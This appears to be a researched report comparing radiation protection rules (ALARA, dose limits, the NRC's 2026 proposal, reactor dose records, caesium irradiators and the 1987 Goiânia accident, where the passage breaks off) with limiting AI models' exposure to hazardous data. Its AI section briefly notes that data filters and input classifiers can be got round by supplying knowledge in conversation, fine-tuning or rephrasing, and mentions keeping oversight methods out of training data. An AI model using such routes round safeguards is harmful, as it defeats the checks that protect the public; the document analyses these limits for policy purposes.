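# Time, distance and shielding for AI models: can limits on exposure to hazardous material replace limits on capability?

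## How radiation protection limits dose, and what the AI version would be

Radiation protection is the practice of keeping people safe from ionising radiation, which has enough energy to damage living cells. Hospitals, nuclear power plants and many laboratories need it because they cannot do their work without X-rays or radioactive material. Under its best-known rule, ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), employers should keep doses as far below the legal limit as cost and social factors reasonably allow. Workers follow it mainly by spending less time near the source, staying further away from it and putting a shield in between.

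Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, have a somewhat similar problem. Their models learn from huge amounts of text, some of which could teach a model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or push it towards bad behaviour. One answer is to cap how capable models may become. Another is to let capability grow and restrict the hazardous material that models are exposed to in training and in use, much as a hospital restricts its radiographers' exposure without giving up X-rays. Whether restricting exposure could replace capping capability depends partly on what ALARA does in radiation protection, where it is one of three rules.

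### Three principles, in order

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations shape most national radiation protection law, bases its system on the principles of justification, optimisation and dose limits. ICRPaedia, its online reference, quotes the wording of these principles.

Justification requires that any decision changing people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". This means weighing the benefits and harms of the whole activity, and radiation may be a small part of the total harm. Shoe shops in the mid-twentieth century used X-ray machines to show customers how their shoes fitted. A lead screen would have cut the dose, but the machines would still have had almost no benefit to justify the exposure.

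Optimisation is the formal name for ALARA. It covers the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each person's dose. The ICRP intends it for activities that have already been justified, and IRPA, the international association of radiation protection societies, tells practitioners not to reopen the question of justification while they optimise. IRPA also stresses that optimisation is different from minimisation, so the best option may not be the one with the lowest dose. When doses are already a tenth of the limit or less, IRPA sees no reason to expect further reductions as a matter of course.

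A dose limit is the legal maximum that one person may receive from all regulated sources combined, and it applies no matter how expensive compliance is. Dose limits cover activities that are already justified. They don't apply to patients, whose doctors weigh the dose against the value of the scan or treatment.

ALARA cannot replace a limit because it balances costs and benefits across everybody, and the cheapest arrangement overall may give most of the dose to a few people. The ICRP guards against this even when doses are below the legal limit, by recommending a "dose constraint" for each source. ICRP's *The Optimisation of Radiological Protection* (2005), a consultation draft, describes the constraint as an upper bound on optimisation. ALARA therefore operates under a ceiling, on activities that somebody has already decided to allow. Its designers never meant it to replace the ceiling or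 the decision to allow the activity.

### Harm with a threshold and harm by chance

Radiation burns and radiation sickness, which specialists call deterministic effects, appear only above a certain dose and get worse as the dose rises. An employer can prevent them completely by keeping everyone below that threshold, so dose limits alone once seemed enough.

With cancer, by contrast, a higher dose makes the disease more likely but not more severe, and most exposed people never develop it. Such effects are called stochastic because chance determines who suffers them. The ICRP draft traces ALARA directly to the recognition of these effects in the 1940s. Nobody could show whether they had a safe threshold, so a person under the limit might still be harmed. In 1950 the Commission responded by asking for exposures at "the lowest possible level". It then softened the wording in stages so that worthwhile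 activities could remain viable, to "as low as practicable" in 1959, "as low as is readily achievable" in 1966, and "as low as is reasonably achievable" in 1973.

The linear no-threshold model assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose, all the way down to zero. If *D* is the dose and *k* a constant, the added risk is *k* × *D*. IRPA notes that the evidence for identifiable risk reaches down to several tens of millisieverts (a unit explained below), while almost all practical decisions concern doses of a few millisieverts a year. Extending the line to those lower doses is an assumption that the profession adopts for the purposes of protection. Some scientists favour a threshold, or even a slight benefit from small doses. If low doses did no harm, ALARA would have no purpose at those doses. Executive Order 14300 calls on the US nuclear regulator to reconsider both the model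 and ALARA (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026, *Don’t scrap ALARA—modernize it*).

The sievert is the international unit of radiation dose, weighted for the harm that different kinds of radiation do to different parts of the body. Doses are usually given in millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert). Americans mostly use the rem, which equals 10 millisieverts. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards*, released in July 2025, puts the average American's dose at 620 millirem (6.2 millisieverts) a year. The yearly limit for an American radiation worker is 5 rem (50 millisieverts).

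Even with a century of physics to draw on, radiation protection specialists cannot measure the quantities in which the law states its limits. They can only calculate them, according to *Radiation protection at CERN* (2013), a guide to practice at the European particle physics laboratory. Dosimeters therefore record a substitute meant to give a conservative estimate.

Planners calculate a group's collective dose by adding up individual doses, in person-rem. Suppose a repair would give one worker 2 rem, but four workers split the job equally. Each receives half a rem, but the collective dose is still 2 person-rem, and under the linear model the expected number of cancers is the same. If the harm occurred only above a threshold dose, splitting the job might prevent it entirely.

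### The arithmetic of a dose

Three formulas describe how time, distance and shielding work. The first is the simplest:

dose = dose rate × time

Halving the time halves the dose. Distance does more. Radiation from a small source spreads over the surface of an ever larger sphere, and the area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so the intensity falls accordingly:

dose rate at *r* metres = dose rate at 1 metre ÷ *r*²

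The rule fails close to a large source such as a contaminated floor, where stepping back a little brings hardly any relief. For shielding, engineers use the half-value layer, the thickness of a given material that cuts a given radiation by half:

dose rate behind *n* half-value layers = unshielded dose rate ÷ 2ⁿ

For the gamma rays of caesium-137, one such layer is roughly 6 or 7 millimetres of lead. Other radiation needs far less shielding, and a sheet of paper may be enough, according to *Guidelines for ALARA* from the CDC, the American public health agency.

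A worker who spends 2 hours at 1 metre from a small source that gives 10 millisieverts an hour at that distance receives 20 millisieverts, two-fifths of the American yearly limit. Better preparation cuts the job to half an hour and the dose to 5 millisieverts. Longer tools let the worker stand at 2 metres, which divides the dose by four, to 1.25 millisieverts. Two half-value layers of lead divide it by four again, to about 0.3 millisieverts, less than the average American receives in three weeks. Using the common round figure of a 5 per cent added risk of fatal cancer per sievert, these measures together reduce the risk from the job from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 64,000.

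The same numbers show why the word "reasonably" is needed. Taken in that order, the shorter job saves 15 millisieverts, the longer tools 3.75 and the lead less than 1. Under the linear model every millisievert avoided is worth the same, so the lead provides a sixteenth of the benefit of the shorter job. If all three cost the same, a manager might sensibly pay for the first and refuse the last. In 1973 the ICRP made this a rule, under which a dose is low enough when the gains from reducing it further equal the costs of doing so. It later relied less on the calculation and more on judgement and consultation, but the logic of diminishing returns still applies.

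*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, points out that in practice the dose depends on each worker's route through the radiation field and the time spent at each place along it, so planners must also consider the sequence of tasks and the size of the crew. Their options include remote handling and waiting for some of the radioactivity to decay before anyone goes in. Waiting weakens the source, and replacing the source with something that is not radioactive eliminates the radiation. Neither measure relies on time near the source, distance or shielding.

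### ALARA in writing on AI so far

Writers on AI have used ALARA, or its British relative ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), to ask how much risk people should accept from an AI system. ALARP requires people to reduce risk until further effort would be disproportionate to the benefit. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applied it to neural networks and other opaque models used in safety-critical engineering. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended it to European legislators as a more workable test than the European Commission's requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible".

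In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would appear infinite and dominate any risk assessment. Their remedy is ALARP, which allows whoever owns the risk to go ahead once reducing it further would cost grossly more than it gains. It is hard to see how this helps, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the rule would never allow the owner to stop. Radiation protection avoids this problem because the expected harm from a millisievert is small and people can put a price on it. The same balancing can work for AI risks that are bounded in this way, but decisions about unbounded risks would need some basis other than optimisation.

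The large literature comparing AI with nuclear technology has mostly focused on subjects other than radiation dose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and sorted them into the early governance of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation, with no theme for radiation dose.

None of these works treats the model as the thing exposed, so the analogy below is this report's own and should be relied on only as far as the two cases are alike. The closest earlier proposal, which does not use radiation terms, is an online forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. It proposed keeping models from reading about their own internal workings and the methods people use to detect and neutralise misaligned AI. Its author accepted that a model that knows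 nothing is safe but useless, but guessed that leaving out this material would make models much safer with almost no loss of general ability.

### Time, distance and shielding for a model

A radiation dose may harm the radiographer who receives it, but a model isn't harmed by taking in instructions for growing a pathogen. The danger is to the people its later users might attack. Because exposure makes the model a possible source of harm, a closer comparison is with steel in a reactor, which becomes radioactive after long exposure to neutrons and can then irradiate people nearby.

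Time can mean several things for a model. During training, it is the number of times the material is repeated, so a document that appears fifty times in the data gives a larger dose than one that appears once. The stage of training may also matter. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, mixes a hazardous page with a vast number of harmless ones, whereas fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, can present the same page among far fewer others. After release, time is the length of a session. A model works from the text of the conversation so far, so more hostile or disturbing material can build up in a long exchange.

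For AI models, the equivalent of distance is separation. A developer can reserve hazardous material for a restricted model and keep it out of the public one. It can run agents, which are models that act on a computer rather than only answer questions, in a sandbox, a closed environment with no connection to the open internet or other agents. Separation is even possible within a single model, if training confines the effects of hazardous text to one set of parameters that engineers can later remove.

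Shielding blocks some of the hazardous material before it reaches the model. In training, this means data filtering, which removes selected documents from the training data. In use, it means an input classifier, a separate program that checks what users send and blocks what it classifies as hazardous. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that anyone can later get round data filtering by supplying the missing knowledge in a conversation or through fine-tuning.

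The measures carry over to AI fairly well, but the formulas do not. AI has no equivalent of the sievert, because developers can count documents, words or repetitions but have no agreed way to weight them by harm. A page of an undergraduate chemistry textbook would count the same as a page of tested synthesis instructions. There is also no inverse-square law for separation, since a sandbox with one overlooked connection may provide no separation at all.

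Layers of protection also combine differently for radiation and AI. Two half-value layers of lead let a quarter of the radiation through, because each stops half of what reaches it. A second copy of the same AI filter catches nothing that the first missed. Combining different filters helps, but only to the extent that they miss different things. People can also rephrase a request that a classifier blocks and try again.

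Two further problems come from the way models learn. First, a model may work out for itself what a filter withheld, whereas radiation absorbed by a wall is gone. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis, though neither subject is a problem alone. Second, much hazardous material is also useful. A worker gains nothing from a dose, but data on pathogens helps a model assist vaccine research as well as an attacker. In the Forum's view, removing all such content would severely degrade legitimate scientific, medical and security uses. Applying ALARA to models would mean weighing that loss against the reduction in exposure.

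Only experiments can establish how harm depends on dose. If hazardous text does nothing below a certain quantity, a fixed maximum is enough. If every document adds a little harm, there is a case for ALARA, which keeps pushing the dose down while taking cost into account. A handful of documents might instead do nearly all the damage, which the linear model does not allow for. Cutting the dose from a million documents to a thousand would then achieve very little. The relationship may also differ between a skill, such as writing attack code, and a disposition, such as a readiness to deceive.

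### Exposure limits and capability limits

An exposure limit restricts which hazardous inputs reach a model, how many, for how long or through what barrier. An inspector would enforce it by examining training data, filters and logs. A capability limit forbids anyone to build, run or release a model above a set level of ability, whatever material it learned from. Enforcing that limit means testing the model, much as a nuclear site can measure the radioactivity of a piece of steel before letting it leave, without reconstructing how long the steel was near the core.

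An exposure limit and a capability limit can give different results for the same model. A strong model that has never read a virology paper, but can derive a dangerous protocol from general biology, meets the exposure limit and may exceed the capability limit. A weak model trained only on attack manuals might exceed the exposure limit but stay within the capability limit.

They also overlap, as the industry's own classification shows. The Forum sorts safeguards into five classes, and the first, "capability limitation", covers anything meant to keep a model from having knowledge or abilities that could enable harm. Its leading example is data filtering. The others are unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge after training, and distillation, which here means making specialised models with abilities in only some fields. Classifiers belong to a different class, detection and intervention,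 and sandboxes to a third, access control. The Forum separates measures that the radiation analogy groups together because it sorts safeguards by what they act on rather than by how they reduce contact with a hazard.

Filtering is both an exposure limit and a capability limit. It limits the material a model is exposed to and, when it works, this limits a narrow set of the model's capabilities. A model without knowledge of nerve agents can still be better than any earlier model at mathematics, programming or persuasion. Proposals to cap capability itself are about that general level of ability, which filtering does not limit.

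Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, see the appeal of acting on the data and compare it to inherently safe design, which safety engineers prefer to protective devices and warnings because it removes a hazard instead of guarding against it. But they doubt that developers can yet predict which abilities such measures will control.

Current practice uses capability mainly as a trigger for safeguards. Under the frameworks that leading developers have published, a model that reaches a given level of dangerous capability must have stronger safeguards, which can include filters and classifiers, before work or release continues. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers use capability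 thresholds in place of a risk that nobody has calculated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also finds that existing thresholds are largely qualitative or tied to capability. It also discusses red lines, which prohibit a risk outright instead of managing it, as the treaties on chemical and biological weapons do.

A red line belongs with justification, the step where the ICRP considers whether anyone should create the hazard at all, before it considers time, distance or shielding. Exposure limits for AI correspond to the next step, optimisation, and a fixed maximum on hazardous training material would resemble a dose limit. Neither determines whether a model of a given power should exist. Someone who wants exposure limits to replace capability limits therefore has to show that exposure limits control the danger on their own, because radiation protection has never relied on ALARA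 alone.

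## Radiation doses at US nuclear plants, and the 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

American nuclear workers have had both a dose limit and ALARA for about half a century, and the government has published figures on their doses every year since 1969. The latest volume is *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants and radioactive material. In 2024, workers with a measurable dose received an average of 0.16 rem, about 3 per cent of the yearly limit of 5 rem.

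That average covers power reactors, fuel factories, spent fuel storage sites, companies that use radiation to look for faults in metal, and makers and distributors of radioactive products. These employers monitored 90,579 people, and 42,352 of them received a measurable dose. The collective dose was 6,816 person-rem, 4,903 of it at power reactors.

### Reactor doses since 1980

According to earlier volumes in the series, the average collective dose was just under 800 person-rem per reactor in 1980, when many plants were making the changes the NRC ordered after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It fell to 203 person-rem by 1994 and 53 by 2024.

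The United States has two main types of power reactor. In a boiling-water reactor, steam from the reactor itself drives the turbines and carries radioactivity into them. A pressurised-water reactor keeps the radioactive water in a separate circuit, so its turbine hall is cleaner and its workers receive less. The NRC's tables give these averages:

| Year | Boiling-water reactors (person-rem each) | Pressurised-water reactors (person-rem each) | All reactors (person-rem each) | Electricity generated, as a share of capacity |
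|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 327 | 137 | 203 | 79% |
| 2001 | 138 | 91 | 107 | 91% |
| 2012 | 120 | 56 | 77 | 87% |
| 2016 | 98 | 31 | 54 | 93% |
| 2024 | 95 | 32 | 53 | 93% |

Between 2012 and 2024 the average collective dose fell by about a fifth at boiling-water reactors and by more than two-fifths at pressurised-water reactors. Almost all of the drop came before 2016, and doses have been roughly flat since. Figures for single years can be misleading, though. The average for pressurised-water reactors fell from 56 person-rem in 2012 to 35 in 2013, then rose to 51 in 2014.

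High individual doses have become rare too. In 1994, 548 reactor workers received 2 rem or more. In 2024, 17 did, out of 81,608 monitored, and nobody reached 3 rem. The legal limit is very unlikely to have caused this decline directly, since it stayed at 5 rem throughout and nobody at a power reactor reached 4 rem even in 1994.

### What brought the doses down

The NRC takes the long decline in doses as a sign that plants have been applying ALARA successfully. That may well be right, but the figures cannot prove it, because no group of American plants operated without ALARA. Plants around the world share dose data through ISOE, a system run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but those data don't provide the missing comparison either, because ALARA is standard practice in the participating countries.

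Before the NRC revised its rules in 1991, it urged plants to follow ALARA but did not require it, and plants had until 1994 to comply with the new version. About four-fifths of the fall in doses since 1980 had already happened by then, so it is hard to credit the legal requirement for most of the reduction. The timing is not evidence that the principle was useless, because plants had been running ALARA programmes for years and 1980 was an unusually bad year.

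A plant's collective dose is the number of exposed workers multiplied by their average dose. Between 1994 and 2024, the number of reactor workers with a measurable dose fell by about half, from 70,884 to 35,720, partly because there were fewer reactors. Their average dose fell slightly more, from 0.30 to 0.14 rem. Each worker's dose depends on the dose rate and the hours of exposure, but the national tables include neither.

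The collective dose at a plant depends heavily on outages, when the plant shuts down for refuelling and maintenance. Shearon Harris, a pressurised-water reactor in North Carolina, had no outage in 2023 and a collective dose of 0.3 person-rem. In 2024 it shut for 33 days to refuel, and the dose was almost 20 person-rem. At River Bend, a boiling-water reactor in Louisiana, the dose fell from 293 person-rem in a year with 148 days of outage to 27 in a year with none.

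Plant owners also had a commercial reason to keep outages short. At a price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1 million in sales for each day it is shut down. Between 1994 and 2001, reactors' output rose from 79 per cent of capacity to 91 per cent, and the dose per reactor fell by nearly half. Less time shut down probably explains a good part of the fall in dose, and owners would have wanted it even if radiation were harmless.

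It can't explain why the dose per reactor halved again from 2001 to 2024, when output stayed close to 90 per cent of capacity. Workers must have been spending less time in radiation areas during each outage, or working in weaker radiation. Dose also doesn't always rise in proportion to outage time. In 2024, pressurised-water reactors had 25 per cent more outage days than in 2023, but their collective dose rose by only 1 per cent.

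Some of the later improvement came from the traditional methods. Crews rehearse difficult jobs on full-size mock-ups so that they spend less time near the source. Robots inspect the tubes of steam generators, and supervisors watch by camera from areas with lower dose rates. For shielding, plants hang lead blankets on pipes or leave water in the pipes while people work nearby.

Other measures weaken the source of radiation, and their main target is cobalt. Hard-wearing valve parts often contain cobalt, as do steel and nickel alloys, where it is a minor impurity. As these surfaces wear and corrode, the cooling water carries traces of cobalt into the reactor core, where neutrons turn it into radioactive cobalt-60. The water then deposits the cobalt-60 inside pipes and pumps outside the core. Cobalt-60 takes more than five years to lose half its radioactivity, so waiting a few days before starting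 work barely reduces the dose from it.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power companies' research body, has spent decades helping plants reduce the buildup of radioactive cobalt in their pipes. Plants can replace worn valve parts with alloys that contain little or no cobalt, and order new steam generators with stricter limits on impurities. They can also add small amounts of zinc to the water, which takes up places in the pipes' oxide layer that cobalt would otherwise occupy. Before a big job, they can dissolve the layer with chemicals and flush it out. Everyone who later works near those pipes then receives a lower dose, even if they take no precautions.

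Changes to the radiation source can also increase it. Many boiling-water reactors began adding hydrogen to their water to stop the steel from cracking. The hydrogen also caused more radioactive nitrogen to travel with the steam to the turbines, raising dose rates there while the plant was running. Operators later found that depositing traces of platinum or similar metals inside the reactor gave the same protection with much less hydrogen. They were managing corrosion, cost and dose together, so even a plant's own engineers might struggle to say how much of a change was made for ALARA.

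Nobody can therefore divide the national decline precisely between time, distance, shielding and source reduction. To try, a researcher would need dose rates measured at the same points in each plant over decades, along with the hours people worked there. Plant closures make the division harder still, because the average falls when a high-dose reactor shuts permanently. The record does show that exposure fell by more than 90% from its 1980 level while reactors kept producing electricity, and that controls on exposure were only part of the cause.

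### The price of a person-rem

ALARA requires plants to stop spending on dose reduction at some point, and the NRC has a figure for where that point could be. Its guidance document NUREG-1530 multiplies the value of a statistical life by the risk of fatal cancer from one rem:

$9 million × 0.00058 ≈ $5,200 per person-rem (in 2014 dollars)

The value of a statistical life is what a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death. If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $9 million. The second number depends on the linear no-threshold model.

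Suppose six workers need five hours each to repair a valve where the dose rate is 0.1 rem an hour. Each would receive 0.5 rem, well within the limit, for a collective dose of 3 person-rem. One half-value layer of lead blankets would halve that to 1.5 person-rem, but the people hanging and removing the blankets would receive 0.3. The net saving is 1.2 person-rem, worth $6,240 at $5,200 per person-rem. If the blankets cost $4,000 to hire and fit, the plant should use them. A second layer would reduce the repair dose by another 0.75 person-rem, but installing and removing it would add 0.3. The net saving would be worth only $2,340, so if the second layer also costs $4,000, the plant can reasonably do without it.

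The NRC reports that the amount companies will pay to avoid a person-rem varies widely across the industry and is generally well above $5,200. Some of this spending makes business sense, since a company may want to keep skilled staff far from their yearly dose limit or avoid bad publicity. The NRC's explanation is that plants feel obliged to adopt any available measure, whether or not it is worth the money.

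At the official price, eliminating the entire 2024 dose at power reactors would be worth about $25 million a year. The same calculation implies that this dose will eventually cause two or three cancer deaths. These figures are open to dispute, but they give people something specific to debate. An AI company deciding whether to add another data filter could not make the same calculation without an equivalent of the rem.

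### Cancer among nuclear workers

INWORKS, an international study of nuclear workers, is one of the best sources of evidence on the risk from low doses, because it follows people who received small doses over many years. Much of the earlier evidence came from survivors of the atomic bombs, who received their doses in an instant.

In a 2023 *BMJ* paper, Richardson and colleagues studied deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues) among 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these workers, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52 per cent per gray of accumulated dose, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. For the gamma rays that most of these workers encountered, one gray is equivalent to 100 rem. Hardly any of them received that much, so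 the 52 per cent is the slope of a line relating death rate to dose, not the increase for a typical worker.

At that slope, someone who receives the 2024 average of 0.16 rem every year for 30 years would accumulate 4.8 rem, which would raise their death rate from solid cancer by about 2.5 per cent. Roughly one American in five dies of such a cancer, so this would add about half a percentage point to the person's chance of dying of one.

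Among workers with less than 10 rem in total, the slope was about twice as steep, though less certain. That would be unexpected if doses in this range had no effect. The study's most obvious weakness is that it had no direct information on smoking, but leaving out lung cancer made only a modest difference, which suggests that smoking does not explain the result. INWORKS cannot show what a single dose of 0.16 rem does, and no study of this kind is likely to, because the extra cancers would be far too few to distinguish from the ordinary ones.

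The NRC takes a similar view of the wider evidence in its 2026 proposal. It stresses how uncertain the risk is at very low doses and points to the ways cells repair damage, but it finds no agreed alternative to the linear model that a regulator could use. It also cites a 2020 review which concluded that the threshold for cancer, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual legal limit for workers.

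### What the NRC proposed in July 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 ordered the review of ALARA and the linear model. It also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed numbers with no duty to reduce doses further. The NRC (2026) announced its proposal on 1 July 2026. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), the proposal would drop ALARA but keep dose limits based on the linear model.

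As recently as 2021, the NRC rejected three petitions asking it to abandon the linear model and drop ALARA. It explained then that a plant complies by taking reasonable measures and does not have to reach the lowest possible dose, and it still considers that the correct reading of the rule. But it now says that in practice inspectors and companies disagree about what is reasonable, enforcement can be inconsistent, and nobody knows when a dose is low enough. It says people have often applied the standards "without a reasonable stopping point". It adds that a national energy emergency and global competition in energy-intensive technologies such as AI make reform urgent.

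The NRC considered clarifying what "reasonable" means but decided that this would not solve the problem for good. It proposes instead to delete the term ALARA from its regulations and guidance and to require a "graded approach to dose management", in which set dose levels trigger progressively stronger measures. AI companies' safety policies use capability thresholds in a broadly similar way.

The NRC gives three example dose levels for workers. An employer must train anyone likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and individually monitor anyone likely to receive more than 0.5 rem. Above 5 rem, the ordinary limit, the employer must follow a special procedure. The training and monitoring rules already exist, so the NRC can assure plants that they won't have to change anything.

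None of the three examples falls between 0.5 and 5 rem, the range where ALARA has mattered most for the more exposed workers. In 2024, 2,115 reactor workers were in this range. The NRC intends to cover it with guidance on measures such as shielding and more detailed planning, but would issue the part on costs after the rule. That part would accept $5,200 per person-rem as a reasonable price, though other methods would also be acceptable. A company could then refuse any measure above that price as long as doses stayed within the limits, and an inspector would have little ground to object.

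For the valve repair above, the graded approach and a properly applied ALARA would give the same answer. The NRC presents its proposal as a return to what ALARA originally meant, but the purposes differ. ALARA is meant to reduce doses that are already below the limit, because they may still cause cancer. The NRC now gives a different main reason for managing those doses, which is to make sure that nobody exceeds the limit. The price per person-rem fits the older purpose much better, because it puts a value on every cancer avoided.

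The proposal would also loosen several other rules. Workers could have planned exposures above certain annual limits if their employer took set precautions and kept their total dose over several years within bounds. Plants could apply for higher limits for the public in some circumstances. The level at which radioactive releases call for corrective action would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem), measured by the dose to a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site. The NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure would increase that person's risk of fatal cancer by about 3.5 in 10,000 at the current level and about 8.7 in 10,000 at the proposed one. The overall limit for the public would remain 100 millirem a year.

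### Why the limit alone was not enough

The executive order pointed towards a simpler rule, a pass-or-fail limit with no requirements for doses below it. Regulators already use such limits for effects with a known threshold, such as skin burns. The NRC considered extending this approach to cancer but rejected it, because there is no scientific agreement that any dose is too low to cause cancer. Specialists once treated cataracts as a threshold effect, but recent research suggests that they may occur by chance at lower doses.

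This part of the NRC's reasoning is hard to fault, and it applies beyond radiation. Without a known threshold below which exposure is harmless, somebody has to decide how much effort to put into reducing the risk that remains under the limit. The NRC could not avoid that decision, so its proposal replaces ALARA with another way of making it.

### Would doses rise?

Critics fear that without ALARA, doses will gradually rise towards the limits. McDermott (2026) asked the NRC and the industry about this for *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, an Associated Press report. The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive regardless of the rules. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said that companies would keep looking for ways to reduce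 doses.

This is fairly convincing for existing reactors, which already have low-cobalt valves and robots, and whose owners still want short outages. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that he did not expect major changes there. He thought the companies designing new, smaller reactors would benefit more from clearer rules. Doses also seem most likely to rise at these new reactors, because designers choose the materials and the thickness of the walls long before any worker enters the building, and design mistakes are expensive to correct.

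The NRC argues that ALARA makes companies spend too much on reducing small doses, yet also that doses will stay about where they are without it. If companies stop buying measures that worked, doses must go up a little. Both claims can be true only if the spending they cut had almost no effect on doses, or if most of the savings come from paperwork.

The NRC expects the whole package to save industry about $9.5 million a year and regulators nearly $1 million more. At $5,200 per person-rem, a dose increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel those savings. This is 30 per cent of the 2024 total for all the reporting industries, and the true break-even point is probably lower because the $5,200 figure is in 2014 dollars. The savings estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, such as faster construction of new reactors. Even so, $9.5 million is a small sum for an industry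 of this size, and it gives little support to the claim that ALARA has been a great economic burden.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told McDermott that the NRC should improve ALARA instead of eliminating it. He thinks the principle became a political target because people wrongly believe it demands the lowest possible dose at any cost. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to clarify what "reasonable" meant and was open to being persuaded that the graded approach would work as well.

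Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, had a mixed opinion of the proposal. She gave an example of how ALARA can go wrong. A worker entering an area with a little airborne radioactivity might wear full protective equipment and a respirator to keep the dose down. The equipment slows the worker and can cause heat stress, which may do more harm than the radiation but isn't counted in the dose.

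But Higley was concerned that the limit would stay at 5 rem a year, when the ICRP recommends an average of 2. The NRC had previously decided against matching the ICRP, because workers were already receiving less than 2 rem and changing the rules would cost money. ALARA helped keep those doses low, so dropping it weakens the argument for the higher limit. Higley suggested that the United States might then need to match other countries. This would probably cost power reactors little, since only 17 of their workers reached 2 rem in 2024.

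Lyman singled out the higher level for radioactive releases as a change that could raise permitted doses. NRC staff member David Garmon replied at a public meeting that 25 millirem was a threshold for reporting and that plants would still have to monitor their releases "down to zero" (American Society for Nondestructive Testing [ASNT], 2026). Older Environmental Protection Agency studies of 412 sites found that releases to the air from most sites caused public doses of no more than 1 millirem a year, and none caused more than 10. Existing sites therefore have little need for the higher level, which again suggests that new sites would use it.

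Several participants at the meeting wanted more time to comment on such a large set of changes. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the proposal was formally published on 15 July and comments were due by 31 August, which gave the public less than seven weeks.

The rule is not yet final. The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026, and officials said in March that they were on course to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that tracks the NRC's rules, listed 31 December as the expected date for this rule, but by September it had moved the date to 17 February 2027. American plants are still legally required to apply ALARA until a final rule takes effect.

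The Energy Department, which sets the radiation rules for its own laboratories and nuclear weapons sites, already dropped ALARA in January 2026. It publishes its workers' doses every year, so its sites should provide the first American evidence of how doses change when a limit remains but ALARA is gone. The NRC's figures will take longer. It published its 2024 figures in March 2026, and at that pace the figures for 2028, the first full year under a rule adopted in February 2027, would not appear until 2030.

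## Caesium irradiators: when the source itself was removed

Nuclear plants could reduce the cobalt in their pipes, but they could not run without radioactivity. Hospitals that use caesium-137 to treat blood can use X-ray machines instead, and the US government has been paying them to switch for more than a decade. The staff who used the caesium machines were already well protected, but the government worried that other people might be harmed if somebody stole or abandoned one.

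### A safe machine with a dangerous core

Donated blood contains white blood cells that can attack a patient whose immune system is too weak to destroy them. This is called graft-versus-host disease, and preventing it is the usual reason for irradiating blood, according to Nuclear News' *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026). Radiation disables the white cells. In a caesium irradiator, a technician puts bags of blood into a heavily shielded chamber, where gamma rays from the caesium irradiate them. Laboratories use similar machines on cell cultures and animals.

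One irradiator in Seattle held 2,900 curies of caesium-137 (the curie measures a source's radioactivity, not the dose a person receives). Without a shield, that much caesium gives about 9.6 grays an hour at one metre, so half an hour there could be fatal. About 13 centimetres of lead, or twenty half-value layers, would cut the dose rate roughly a millionfold, to about 0.01 milligrays an hour. The shield is built into the machine, and the technician never handles the source.

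The irradiators use caesium chloride, a salt that dissolves easily and crumbles into powder. Manufacturers press it into a solid lump and seal it inside two steel capsules. If the capsules break, the powder sticks to skin, travels on clothes and gets into food. Time, distance and shielding are then of little use, because someone who has swallowed the powder carries the source inside them, with no distance or shielding, until the body gets rid of it.

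### Goiânia, 1987

Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, moved to new premises and left a caesium machine behind. The clinic did not tell the national nuclear authority, although its licence required it to. Most of the old building was demolished, and the treatment rooms stood derelict with the machine still inside. The machine was used to treat cancer rather than blood, but it contained the same caesium salt, with about half the radioactivity of the Seattle source.

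The fullest account of what followed is *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), which the International Atomic Energy Agency prepared with Brazilian experts. In September 1987, two men who had heard rumours of valuable equipment removed the part containing the source and took it home in a wheelbarrow. Both soon began vomiting and blamed something they had eaten. Within days, one of them pierced the capsule with a screwdriver. He thought the contents might be gunpowder and tried to light them.

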